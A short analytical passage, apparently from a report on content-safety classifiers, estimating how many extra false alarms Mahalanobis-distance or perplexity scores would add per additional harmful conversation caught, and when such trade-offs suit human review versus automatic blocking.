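The number of extra false alarms for each additional catch depends largely on how many harmless conversations are unfamiliar. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 conversations a day, of which 100 contain harms like MOOD's unseen ones and 1,000 are harmless but as unfamiliar as the Swahili set. The guard alone would catch about 31 of the harmful ones and raise about 990 false alarms. Adding the Mahalanobis distance would catch about seven more but roughly double the false alarms, with about 145 extra for each additional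 catch. That figure would fall to about 11 if the training data already included examples of the unfamiliar text. Adding perplexity instead would catch about five more, with about 22 extra false alarms for each, without needing those examples.

Those drawbacks could be acceptable if a reviewer checks the flagged conversations and the harms are serious, since the guard would otherwise have let them through. They would be hard to justify for a filter that blocks answers automatically, especially if its users often bring up new subjects or write in other languages. In either case, the density scores are a useful addition to a classifier, but none of these studies shows that they could replace one.
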